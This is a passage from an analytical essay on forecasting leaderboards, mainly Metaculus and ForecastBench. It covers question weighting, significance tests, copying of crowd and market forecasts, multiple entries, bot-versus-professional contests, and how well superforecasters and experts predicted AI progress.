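| Group of two related questions | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Group of three | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Group of six (the largest) | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| Similar but not logically linked | Metaculus' judgment | – |

A group of related questions might ask whether a number will be above 0, above 1 and above 2. About 40% of the questions had a weight of 1, and the rest had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so 300 questions counted as roughly 210.

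The group formula depends only on the size of the group. By the effective-number formula, counting a pair as 1.06 questions implies a correlation of 0.89, while counting a group of 64 as about six implies 0.16. A correlation of 0.89 is sensible for two nearly identical thresholds, such as whether a model will score above 40% and whether it will score above 41%. But the group formula would give the same weights to a pair asking about 40% and 90%, even though those questions are quite different.

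The weights changed the rankings a lot. A bot that Metaculus had built on GPT-4o rose from 13th to 6th, largely because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms that together now counted as 1.5. Another bot, written by a Metaculus employee, fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus concluded that a ranking based on that many questions still contains a lot of noise. It believes the weights reduce this noise, but the changes in rank don't show which ranking was more accurate. To check, we would need to see which one better predicted the bots' scores on new questions.

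Metaculus now weights questions in its ordinary tournaments too. According to Metaculus, a forecaster's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, each multiplied by its question's weight, and any weight other than 1 appears beside the question.

### Testing whether a weighted lead is real

To compare two forecasters, Metaculus takes the questions that both answered and calculates the Peer scores they would have received if nobody else had entered. It calls these head-to-head scores. It then runs a weighted t-test, a standard test of whether an average differs from zero, adjusted for the weights:

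1. Calculate the weighted average and weighted SD of the head-to-head scores.
2. Divide the SD by the square root of the total weight to get the standard error.
3. Look up the critical value of t, using the total weight minus 1 as the degrees of freedom.
4. The 95% interval is the weighted average plus or minus the critical value times the standard error.

Suppose one bot leads another by an average of 5 points, with an SD of 25, over 100 questions. With equal weights, the standard error is 2.5 and the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 9.96, so the lead is barely significant. Now suppose 40 of the questions have a weight of 1 and 60 have a weight of 0.5, for a total weight of 70. If the average and SD stay the same and the total weight is used as the sample size, the standard error rises to 3.0 and the interval runs from about −1 to 11, so the lead is no longer significant.

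The t-test works best when scores follow a bell curve, but forecasting scores contain extreme values. One of Metaculus' bots gave the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, and the song won. The bot lost 383 Peer points, enough to lower its average over 100 questions by nearly 4 points.

Metaculus therefore checked the results with a weighted bootstrap, which doesn't assume a bell curve. Each run draws at random from the real questions, choosing heavily weighted ones more often and allowing the same question to be drawn more than once, until the number drawn equals the total weight. It then adds up the scores. After many runs, the lead is significant if the total is positive in more than 97.5% of them.

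The bootstrap gave narrower intervals than the t-test, though Metaculus had expected it to be more cautious. In one extreme case, a bot's questions had a total weight of only five. The t-test interval for its average lead over the professionals ran from −115 to +130, while the bootstrap interval ran from −4 to +10. If a bot has five scores and all are positive, every bootstrap sample will have a positive average, however lucky those scores were. Metaculus therefore chose the t-test as its standard method.

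Neither method fully accounts for correlated questions. Metaculus acknowledges that its weights don't capture all the links between questions, and both tests treat two questions with a weight of 1 as independent. That assumption could be badly wrong in a contest made up only of AI questions. Even a correlation of 0.02 among 100 such questions would reduce their effective number to about 34.

### Choosing weights after the results

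An organiser who has seen the scores could choose the winner by choosing the weights. In the contest with 40 benchmark questions, suppose Uma beats Walt by 2 Peer points on every benchmark question and Walt beats Uma by 2 on each of the other ten questions. Uma wins with equal weights and with Metaculus' formula. Walt wins with weights based on the effective number and with equal weight for each topic. All four weightings are defensible, so the organiser could justify either result.

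Metaculus warns that once the results are in, you can usually find a scoring method that supports the answer you prefer. Yet it published its 2024 question weights in late September, after many questions had resolved, and they moved its own GPT-4o bot up seven places. There is no sign of favouritism, since the same weights moved its employee's bot down 18. Metaculus planned to assign weights at launch from the next contest onwards, which also keeps the scoring proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities.

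Fixed weights can still be gamed through how questions are grouped. Six benchmark thresholds count as 2.4 questions if the organiser labels them a group and as six if it doesn't. On a site where users suggest questions, someone bullish on AI could suggest many differently worded questions about the same trend. Weighting by topic limits the gain, but people can then dispute where one topic ends and another begins.

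### What ForecastBench's 50-day wait shows

ForecastBench's 50-day wait for new models is based on an analysis of how stable its rankings are. According to Dominus, rankings on market questions grow more stable over time but level off at a correlation of around 0.8 to 0.9. In a table of 273 entries like the one Dominus studied, the top quarter has 68 entries. If about 70% of them stay in the top quarter, about 20 would be replaced.

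A separate preliminary table ranks models on dataset questions alone once at least 225 of them have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. In July 2026, it ranked 17 submissions above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute said these rankings weren't final but that its stability analysis suggested they were robust.

However, 225 dataset questions contain less information than 225 independent ones. Of the 6,402 ForecastBench questions that *Pitfalls* breaks down, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Another 509 asked whether a share price or similar figure would be higher on a later date, so a rise in the stock market would make the answer to many of them Yes at once. Models also forecast the same dataset question for up to eight dates, so some forecasts nearly repeat others.

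A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. In a year of fast AI progress, Vic would lead Sara after 50 days and still lead her after 300. To find out whether his rank reflected skill, ForecastBench would have to compare rankings from periods when AI progressed at different speeds.

### Showing how certain a rank is

Bridgewater, an investment firm, used a Metaculus contest to find undergraduates it might hire. Afterwards it asked how much someone's rank would change if the contest ran again, and whether the difference between fifth and tenth place meant anything. Metaculus had no ready answer. It later suggested publishing a 95% interval next to each score, and did so in its spring 2026 contest, where 173 bots competed on 297 questions.

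| Rank by total score | Bot | Average Peer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| 6 | cassi | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

The winner's interval overlaps with those of all nine bots below it in the top ten. Preseen-Chestnut is only fifth because it answered fewer questions, which also explains its wide interval. Two other bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 questions. Metaculus ranks by total score to encourage bots to answer more questions, which narrows the intervals.

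Two forecasters' scores can differ detectably even when their intervals overlap. Forecasters who answer the same questions share much of their luck, so the gap between them can be more certain than either score. Merkle and Hartman compared two IARPA systems whose 90% intervals on one measure of skill overlapped, running from 0.564 to 0.635 and from 0.546 to 0.606, but the interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.050, which excludes zero. These intervals reflect only an arbitrary choice about how to label the answers, so they understate the role of luck in the outcomes, but the same logic applies to any paired comparison. A leaderboard can test each pair directly, as FutureSearch did, and put forecasters in the same tier when the test can't separate them.

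When many entrants are tested, a 95% test will also find "significant" skill in some who have none. Dominus tested whether each of 527 ForecastBench entries had beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters passed the ordinary test, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, but no entry passed after a correction for running 527 tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for those two are still worth reading, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Metaculus avoids the problem by choosing its best bots on one set of questions and then testing them as a single team on another.

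An organiser could answer Bridgewater's question more directly by resampling the questions thousands of times, ranking everyone each time and publishing each person's range of ranks. A range such as "between 2nd and 19th" is easier to understand than an interval around a Peer score. For AI questions, the organiser should resample whole topics instead of single questions, so that the 40 benchmark questions are drawn or left out together. This would make the ranges much wider, but they still wouldn't reflect the effect of how fast AI progressed that year, because all the questions come from the same year.

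## What happens when entrants copy the crowd or enter many times?

A forecaster can rank well without luck or judgment by copying a displayed forecast that beats most of the site's users. Metaculus' community prediction averages a Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten of the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Anyone who copied it at every moment would have done as well.

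### Why copying pays

Suppose four people put the chance that a model will pass a benchmark threshold at 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. The median is 30%, and Yusuf, who knows nothing about AI, copies it. He beats the average whatever the outcome, with a Peer score of +17.6 if the answer is Yes and +2.6 if it is No.

This happens because the log score worsens faster the further a forecast moves from the outcome. People whose errors scatter in both directions therefore lose more when they err away from the outcome than they gain when they err toward it. Yusuf's 30% is also the average of the four forecasts, and an average forecast never has a worse log score than the average of the individual log scores. A median can score worse than that average if the forecasts are lopsided, but over many questions the community prediction scores much better.

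Good Judgment Open's accuracy score and Metaculus' older Relative score compared people with the median, so someone who copied the crowd scored about zero. The Peer score compares them with the mean, which gives copiers a positive score. If a copier averaging +14.8 joined Sylvain's example contest, which has 30 questions and a $1,000 pool, the copier would win about $94, while the person who averaged +10 with their own forecasts would win $43.

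When Metaculus announced its current medals, a reader asked whether someone could collect endless Baseline points by copying the crowd. Metaculus agreed that a constant copier would get a high score, said that hiding the community prediction at first helped "somewhat", and promised to act if copying became a problem. One of its ideas was an accuracy measure that ignores forecasts on or near the community prediction. If the measure ignored forecasts within two points of the crowd, Yusuf could get around it by forecasting 33% when the crowd is at 30%. This would lower his expected Peer score by only about 0.2 points if the true chance was 30%. The measure would also give no credit to people who did their own research and agreed with the crowd.

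Copying can also make the crowd slower to react to news. Suppose 25 people have forecast on a question, and 15 of them copied the crowd's forecast of 30%. A lab makes an announcement, and all ten independent forecasters move to 80%. The unweighted median stays at 30% until some of the copiers update their forecasts. Metaculus reduces this problem by giving recent forecasts more weight.

### The hidden period

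Many Metaculus tournament questions open with a hidden period, during which the site doesn't show the community prediction. Suppose a question is open for 30 days and the first three are hidden. If Yusuf waits for the reveal and copies the community prediction from then on, he misses a tenth of the question, and a score of +14.8 becomes +13.3. He keeps most of the score without doing any work. In the medal table that divides total Peer scores by coverage, he loses nothing once his total coverage is above 30, because 13.3/0.9 is 14.8.

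Metaculus can therefore make the hidden period count for more. Metaculus explains that if the period's coverage weight is 50%, a person who doesn't forecast during it can have at most 50% coverage, however short the period was. The weight can be as high as 100%. Under the old tournament rule, which multiplied prizes by coverage, a 50% weight would have halved Yusuf's prize.

A copier can still enter a quick guess on the first day and replace it with the crowd's forecast at the reveal. If the guess is average and the guess and the copied forecast each count for half of his score, he gets half of 14.8, or 7.4, which is well above the typical forecaster's +2. If Polymarket has a market on the same event, he may also be able to copy its price, which is public from the first day and which Metaculus can't hide.

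A spot score taken when the community prediction is revealed removes any gain from copying that prediction, but not from copying an outside price. Metaculus' bot-only contests are stricter. Open questions show no community prediction, and only a bot's forecast at closing time counts, according to *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. By spring 2026 each question was open for only 90 minutes. Metaculus also kept its professionals' forecasts on questions shared with the bots private so that bots couldn't copy them.

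### Copied prices on ForecastBench

On market questions, the prompts for ForecastBench's main table include the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due, which gives many entrants a forecast to copy. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that several models repeated this price. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

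GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on market questions at the time, even though several newer models had joined the benchmark. Copying also hid how fast models were improving. The best Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year among models that were given market prices, and by 0.036 a year among models that had neither prices nor tools.

An entrant copying market prices can do better by looking up the current price than by repeating one that is ten days old. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 questions and found Brier scores of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the price on the due date. Removing the price from the prompt would not prevent copying for long. Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to search for relevant markets without being told to.

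### The copier line

Dominus then tested whether entries add anything to the market price. The August 2026 analysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. For each entry, Dominus calculated the average gap between its Brier score and the market's, then recalculated the gap on 2,000 random resamples of the entry's questions to get a 95% interval. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests limited the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

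The test compares entries with the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the one in the prompts. An entry that copied the prompt's price exactly would have trailed the newer price by about 0.0076 on average. Some of the 442 that Dominus describes as worse than the price they were shown may therefore have done no worse than that price, and an entry that narrowly improved on it would have got no credit.

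About 90 of the 527 entries were close enough to the market price for luck to explain the gap. If none of these had a real edge, about two would look significantly better than the market by chance, and two did before the correction. Dominus still takes those two seriously because other people had already singled them out. That is a good reason for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi AI's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had scored so well on the same leaderboard.

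Dominus' main proposal is to show on the leaderboard what a copier would score. The table uses the Brier Index, where higher scores are better.

| Entry, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
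| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have scored better by submitting the price unchanged, but without this line a reader could take 68.1 as a sign of considerable skill because it is far above 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the 70.9 that anyone could get by copying the prompt's price. Dominus proposes that ForecastBench publish the line and each entry's margin over the market. The Institute would need to recalculate the line regularly, because the index shifts as questions resolve. The due-date line fell from 76.3 in April to 72.3 in August.

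ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price, and the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. This is strong evidence that the price itself made the difference for those models. No such comparison exists for outside entrants, whose developers don't publish their prompts.

For these entrants, Dominus could measure only how closely their forecasts matched the market price. An anonymous entry called red-lizard came within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions, and blue-turtle did so on 58%. Of the 531 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the price. This doesn't prove copying, because many prices were near 0 or 100%, so a forecaster who had never seen the price would often land close to it. Dominus adds that the copying rates rise steeply if the threshold is any wider than half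 a point.

The superforecasters also had the market price. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price as evidence is sensible, but it could produce the same forecast as copying it.

Whether copying matters depends on what a reader wants from the ranking. Someone who needs the most accurate probability should welcome a system that uses market prices. But a copier's high score tells a reader little about how it would do on questions that no market covers, which include many narrow questions about AI. Good Judgment says an AI that relies on market trackers will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. It cites a set of Federal Reserve decisions on which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. According to Dominus, the Financial Times found that an AI only matched the market on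 these decisions, and interpreted this as a lack of judgment about when the market is wrong.

### Entering many times

Someone who can enter a contest repeatedly needs only one lucky entry. If ten entries are equally skilled and their luck is independent, the luckiest will land about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. With 100 entries, the figure is about 2.5.

The 95% intervals around the top ten bots' average scores in Metaculus' spring 2026 contest were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points for each average. Suppose a developer entered ten equally good bots, each with a true average of 15.6. The best of them could be expected to average about 18.9 (15.6 + 1.5 × 2.2), which was the winner's actual average. A single bot scoring 15.6 on every question would have come fifth.

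Identical entries get identical scores, so entering many times helps only if the entries differ. If the correlation between their scores is r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r) compared with independent entries. Ten bots built on similar models might have a correlation of 0.75, which would halve the gain to about 1.7 points. Someone exploiting repeated entry would therefore make the forecasts as different as possible. With three coin-toss questions, eight accounts can cover every combination of answers, so one of them is certain to get all three right.

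On AI questions, an entrant might need only two accounts to get a good record. One could forecast fast progress on every benchmark and the other slow progress, and whichever account is right will look skilled all year. The owner can then show the good record to a client and abandon the other account. Pseudonyms such as red-lizard make this harder to spot, because readers can't tell how many entries came from the same developer.

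Large numbers of weak entries can also make the crowd's forecast less accurate. Wilson reports that in Metaculus' summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12.08 points per question. A site that gave that many bots equal weight in its community prediction could get a less accurate forecast than it would from a few good bots.

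### Rules on accounts, teams and bots

Metaculus (2025) allows one entry per person in its competitions. Anyone who enters more than once, including by using several email addresses, identities or devices, loses all their entries and faces disqualification. People can't share an account or compete as a team under one account unless a contest allows it. In a contest run with RAND, Metaculus also required people to register with a school email address to qualify for prizes. A second school address is harder to get than a second free email account.

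Bots can't win prizes unless a contest's rules allow it. Metaculus lets bots enter the Metaculus Cup, its main contest for people, to test their forecasting skill without prizes, and offers prizes for bots in separate contests. People in ordinary contests may use AI tools if their final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding.

In the bot contests, the concern is the opposite, that a person might be helping. Under the rules for Metaculus' 2024 series, changing a bot to do well on open questions counted as having a human in the loop. Developers could improve their bots between questions and start them by hand, but they could not paste in forecasts themselves. Each team could enter only one bot.

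Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires bots to explain each forecast in a comment. Developers must share their code or a description of it, and let Metaculus inspect the code. Each user can have only one prize-eligible bot, which limits how much money a developer can win but not how many places they can take on the leaderboard. Two bots with the company Preseen's name finished second and fifth that spring. Metaculus itself ran 65 bots, which couldn't win prizes, to compare AI models.

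Metaculus can catch some duplicate accounts through the payment details and tax forms that winners have to provide, but those checks miss anyone who wants a rank and not the prize money. It also can't easily tell whether a forecast reflects the person's own understanding, since an 18% copied from an AI looks the same as an 18% that took a day of research.

### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions a season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. This suggests luck decides much of the order. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup.

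In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville reported that by 20 August a bot called laertes led the best person by 661 points to 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, but the standings are public. AI systems then finished first and second, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) and the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026).

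One contest of 50 questions can't establish whether bots or people forecast better, but the bots' win is more impressive given the size of the field. A Metaculus tournament can attract hundreds of people, and the luckiest of them usually gets a large boost. However, bots in the Cup may be able to see the community prediction after the hidden period, and they can easily update every forecast daily. Their rank may therefore partly reflect copying and frequent updating.

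### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's private contests between professionals and bots offer a better comparison because the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Each side is a team, and a negative head-to-head score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
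| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

Suppose the professionals gave an 80% chance of Yes on a yes/no question that resolves Yes. A score of −20 would mean the bots gave 65.5%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave 79.8%. The move from −1.25 to −0.26 between the last two seasons could easily be chance (p = 0.784), but chance is unlikely to explain the larger change since 2025.

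The latest result is a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the averages were close.

Individual professionals still did well. In a combined ranking with the bots, they would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. But professionals can read each other's forecasts and comments, while each bot works alone. A professional's individual score therefore partly reflects the group's skill, and a weaker member could rise in the ranking by following the stronger ones.

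### Finding skilled people when anyone can use a bot

If an AI forecasts as well as the best people, almost anyone who copies it will rank near the top of a leaderboard. FutureSearch's forecaster answered one of Astral Codex Ten's questions in five minutes for $8. At that price, forecasting the whole Metaculus Cup would cost about $400. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that ordinary chatbots were about six months behind the specialised systems and expected the chatbots to match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

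This would be a problem for an employer like Bridgewater that uses a contest to find people to hire, though not for a reader who only wants accurate probabilities. A high rank might show that a candidate understands the world, or only that they chose a good AI system and followed it. Choosing well is useful, but an employer can buy the same system without hiring anyone.

Dominus' copier line suggests instead scoring entrants on how much they improve on a strong AI forecast made at the same time. An entrant who copied that forecast would score zero, and one who knew when to disagree with it would score higher. Entrants could still gain by copying a better AI, so the forecast used for comparison has to come from one of the best available.

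Even then, the improvement would be hard to measure. The spring 2026 interval implies that the gap between the professional and bot teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. With that much variation, the sample-size formula for comparing two forecasters gives about 800 independent questions to confirm a true lead of 1.25 points, and almost 19,000 for a lead of 0.26 points. A person would need a much larger lead over AI to confirm it in a 50-question contest.

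## Do the best general forecasters also forecast AI best?

Superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitical questions, and a general leaderboard covers everything from elections to music awards. Using such a record to choose whose AI forecasts to believe assumes that the skill carries over. Even crowds forecast some subjects better than others. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 domains but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*.

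### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The best-known comparison on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

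Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
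| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the questions were not independent. If they had been, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they count as a single question, the results favour the experts by only about 2.8 to 1, which is weak evidence. The true figure is in between, probably nearer the lower end. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, which this average leaves out.

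The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

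So the superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI. Expecting little change usually makes forecasts more accurate. Individual participants failed to beat a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. They also failed to beat a forecast that extended the current trend, and so did their median forecast, although it was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. A forecaster could therefore build a good general record partly by expecting little to happen, and that record would be a poor guide to their accuracy on AI when progress is fast.

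The correlations between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and views of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Knowing who scored best on benchmark questions therefore does little to settle an argument about AI and human extinction. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

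### Forecasting AI progress in 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, ran a survey that asked only about AI. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and its 421 respondents could skip any question, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The combined forecast is the median of the respondents' median forecasts. Epoch AI compared it with the actual results.

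| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
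| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The crowd did well on most of the benchmarks, badly on Cybench and worst on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure; the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

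The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right only because two large errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the top score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

The o3 announcement affected the leaderboard too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three of its staff among 413 entrants. Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th of the 275 who answered after the announcement. Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th in that later group. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before the announcement. If the same scores produced both sets of ranks, only eight of the top 41 had answered before the announcement, although early entrants made up a third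 of the field. Kokotajlo was in the top 6% of people with the same information, but the top 10% overall. A contest about a fast-moving subject should have everyone forecast on the same date, or at least rank people only against others who answered at the same time.

Neither Epoch AI nor AI Futures Project states the scoring formula. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, so bad answers lost many more points than good answers gained, as with a log score. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own entry anonymous. His colleagues still competed under his rules. There is no sign that he favoured them, but some decisions required judgment. In 2025 AI Digest expected to leave unresolved a question about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because the company had changed its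 rating system, but the final results count it as a Yes. The median forecast was 30%, so if the leaderboard scored the question, people who had doubted that the rating would rise lost points.

The survey also asked when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Half of the respondents said 2030 or earlier. This group forecast faster progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but it scored about the same on the research benchmarks as the group expecting a later date (mean −0.014 against +0.059, where higher is better; p = 0.39). AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts from people with a median date of 2030 would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for that date, but the later group's forecasts were about as accurate. Disagreements about timelines are often about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI points to Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder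 of the AI company Mechanize, whose timelines differ by decades largely because they disagree about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards human-level AI.

A ranking from this survey is based on about ten resolved questions, and AI Digest found that answers to most of them were positively correlated. People who expected fast progress on one benchmark tended to expect it on the others, so a high rank may mostly reflect the right general level of optimism about AI progress in 2025.

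### Are AI forecasters overconfident?

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) complained that many people are very confident about where AI is going and would have been just as confident five years earlier. He urged readers to write down their forecasts because it is hard to remember later what they had thought impossible.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at the Metaculus community's forecasts on 16 questions with numerical answers. Half of the results should fall inside the middle 50% of a well-calibrated forecast, but only two of the 16 did. If the questions had been independent, a well-calibrated crowd would have done that badly about 0.2% of the time. They weren't independent, so the true probability is higher. Both results inside the range were counts of research papers, which tend to follow a steady trend.

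The 2025 survey gives a milder picture. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about 77% of the ranges did across the seven numerical questions in the table above. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Only about a third of the respondents who answered these questions gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones. In a year with one more surprise like revenue, the overall figure would also have been considerably lower.

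People who make public predictions often err in the opposite direction. *2025 in AI predictions* found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's capabilities, though its author warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. Invited superforecasters, by contrast, were too cautious, and the survey's respondents were roughly right about benchmarks.

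### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy experts and superforecasters about AI, and it plans to continue through 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters differ little, but where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress, as they did in 2022. If progress stays fast for another few years, the experts would again be more accurate, and if it slows, the superforecasters would be.

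*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) splits the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts. About half came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. The experts therefore disagree enough for outcomes to show whose forecasts are more accurate, and three years of monthly questions will cover a range of conditions. But the Institute had published no accuracy results for the panel by early December 2026.

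### Ranking general skill, AI skill or both

A platform could use its general leaderboard to identify good AI forecasters. That ranking would rest on hundreds of questions from unrelated subjects, so luck would matter less. But it would also reward knowledge and habits that may not help with AI, including the caution that hurt superforecasters in 2022.

An AI-only leaderboard measures skill at forecasting AI directly, but with very little data. There are few questions about AI, and they often take a long time to resolve and depend on the same underlying trend. When Open Philanthropy reviewed 111 questions that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, so someone who had answered all 111 would have had only 69 results after four years, many of them related.

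A blended ranking starts with the general record and gives more weight to AI questions as they resolve:

blended score = w × AI average + (1 − w) × general average, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of independent AI questions the forecaster has answered. This is the same shrinkage that Metaculus imitates with virtual questions, except that a newcomer to AI starts from their own general record instead of zero. The general average should leave out AI questions so that no result counts twice.

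The best k comes from comparing two sources of error. An average over n AI questions has an error variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the score on one question. The general record has an error variance of τ², where τ measures how far people's true AI skill typically lies from their general skill. The most accurate blend weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so

w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²) = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

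and k = σ²/τ². Suppose scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 25 Peer points, and AI skill typically differs from general skill by 5 points. Then k is 625/25 = 25, and the two records count equally after 25 independent AI questions. If the two skills typically differ by 10 points, k falls to about 6, and if they differ by 2.5 points, it rises to 100.

For example, suppose two forecasters, Xenia and Zoe, have long general records. Xenia averages +12 on general questions and +4 on AI, while Zoe averages +3 and +16. Higher scores are better, and k is 25.

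| Independent AI questions | Weight on AI record | Xenia | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 4.6 | 16% | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| 19 | 43% | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 67% | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 80% | 5.6 | 13.4 |

Zoe overtakes Xenia after about 19 independent questions. AI questions share a cause, so 50 of them can carry only as much information as about 4.6 independent ones, and at 4.6 Xenia is still well ahead. A platform that asked both of them 50 AI questions and put 50 into the formula might rank Zoe first, trusting the AI record far too early.

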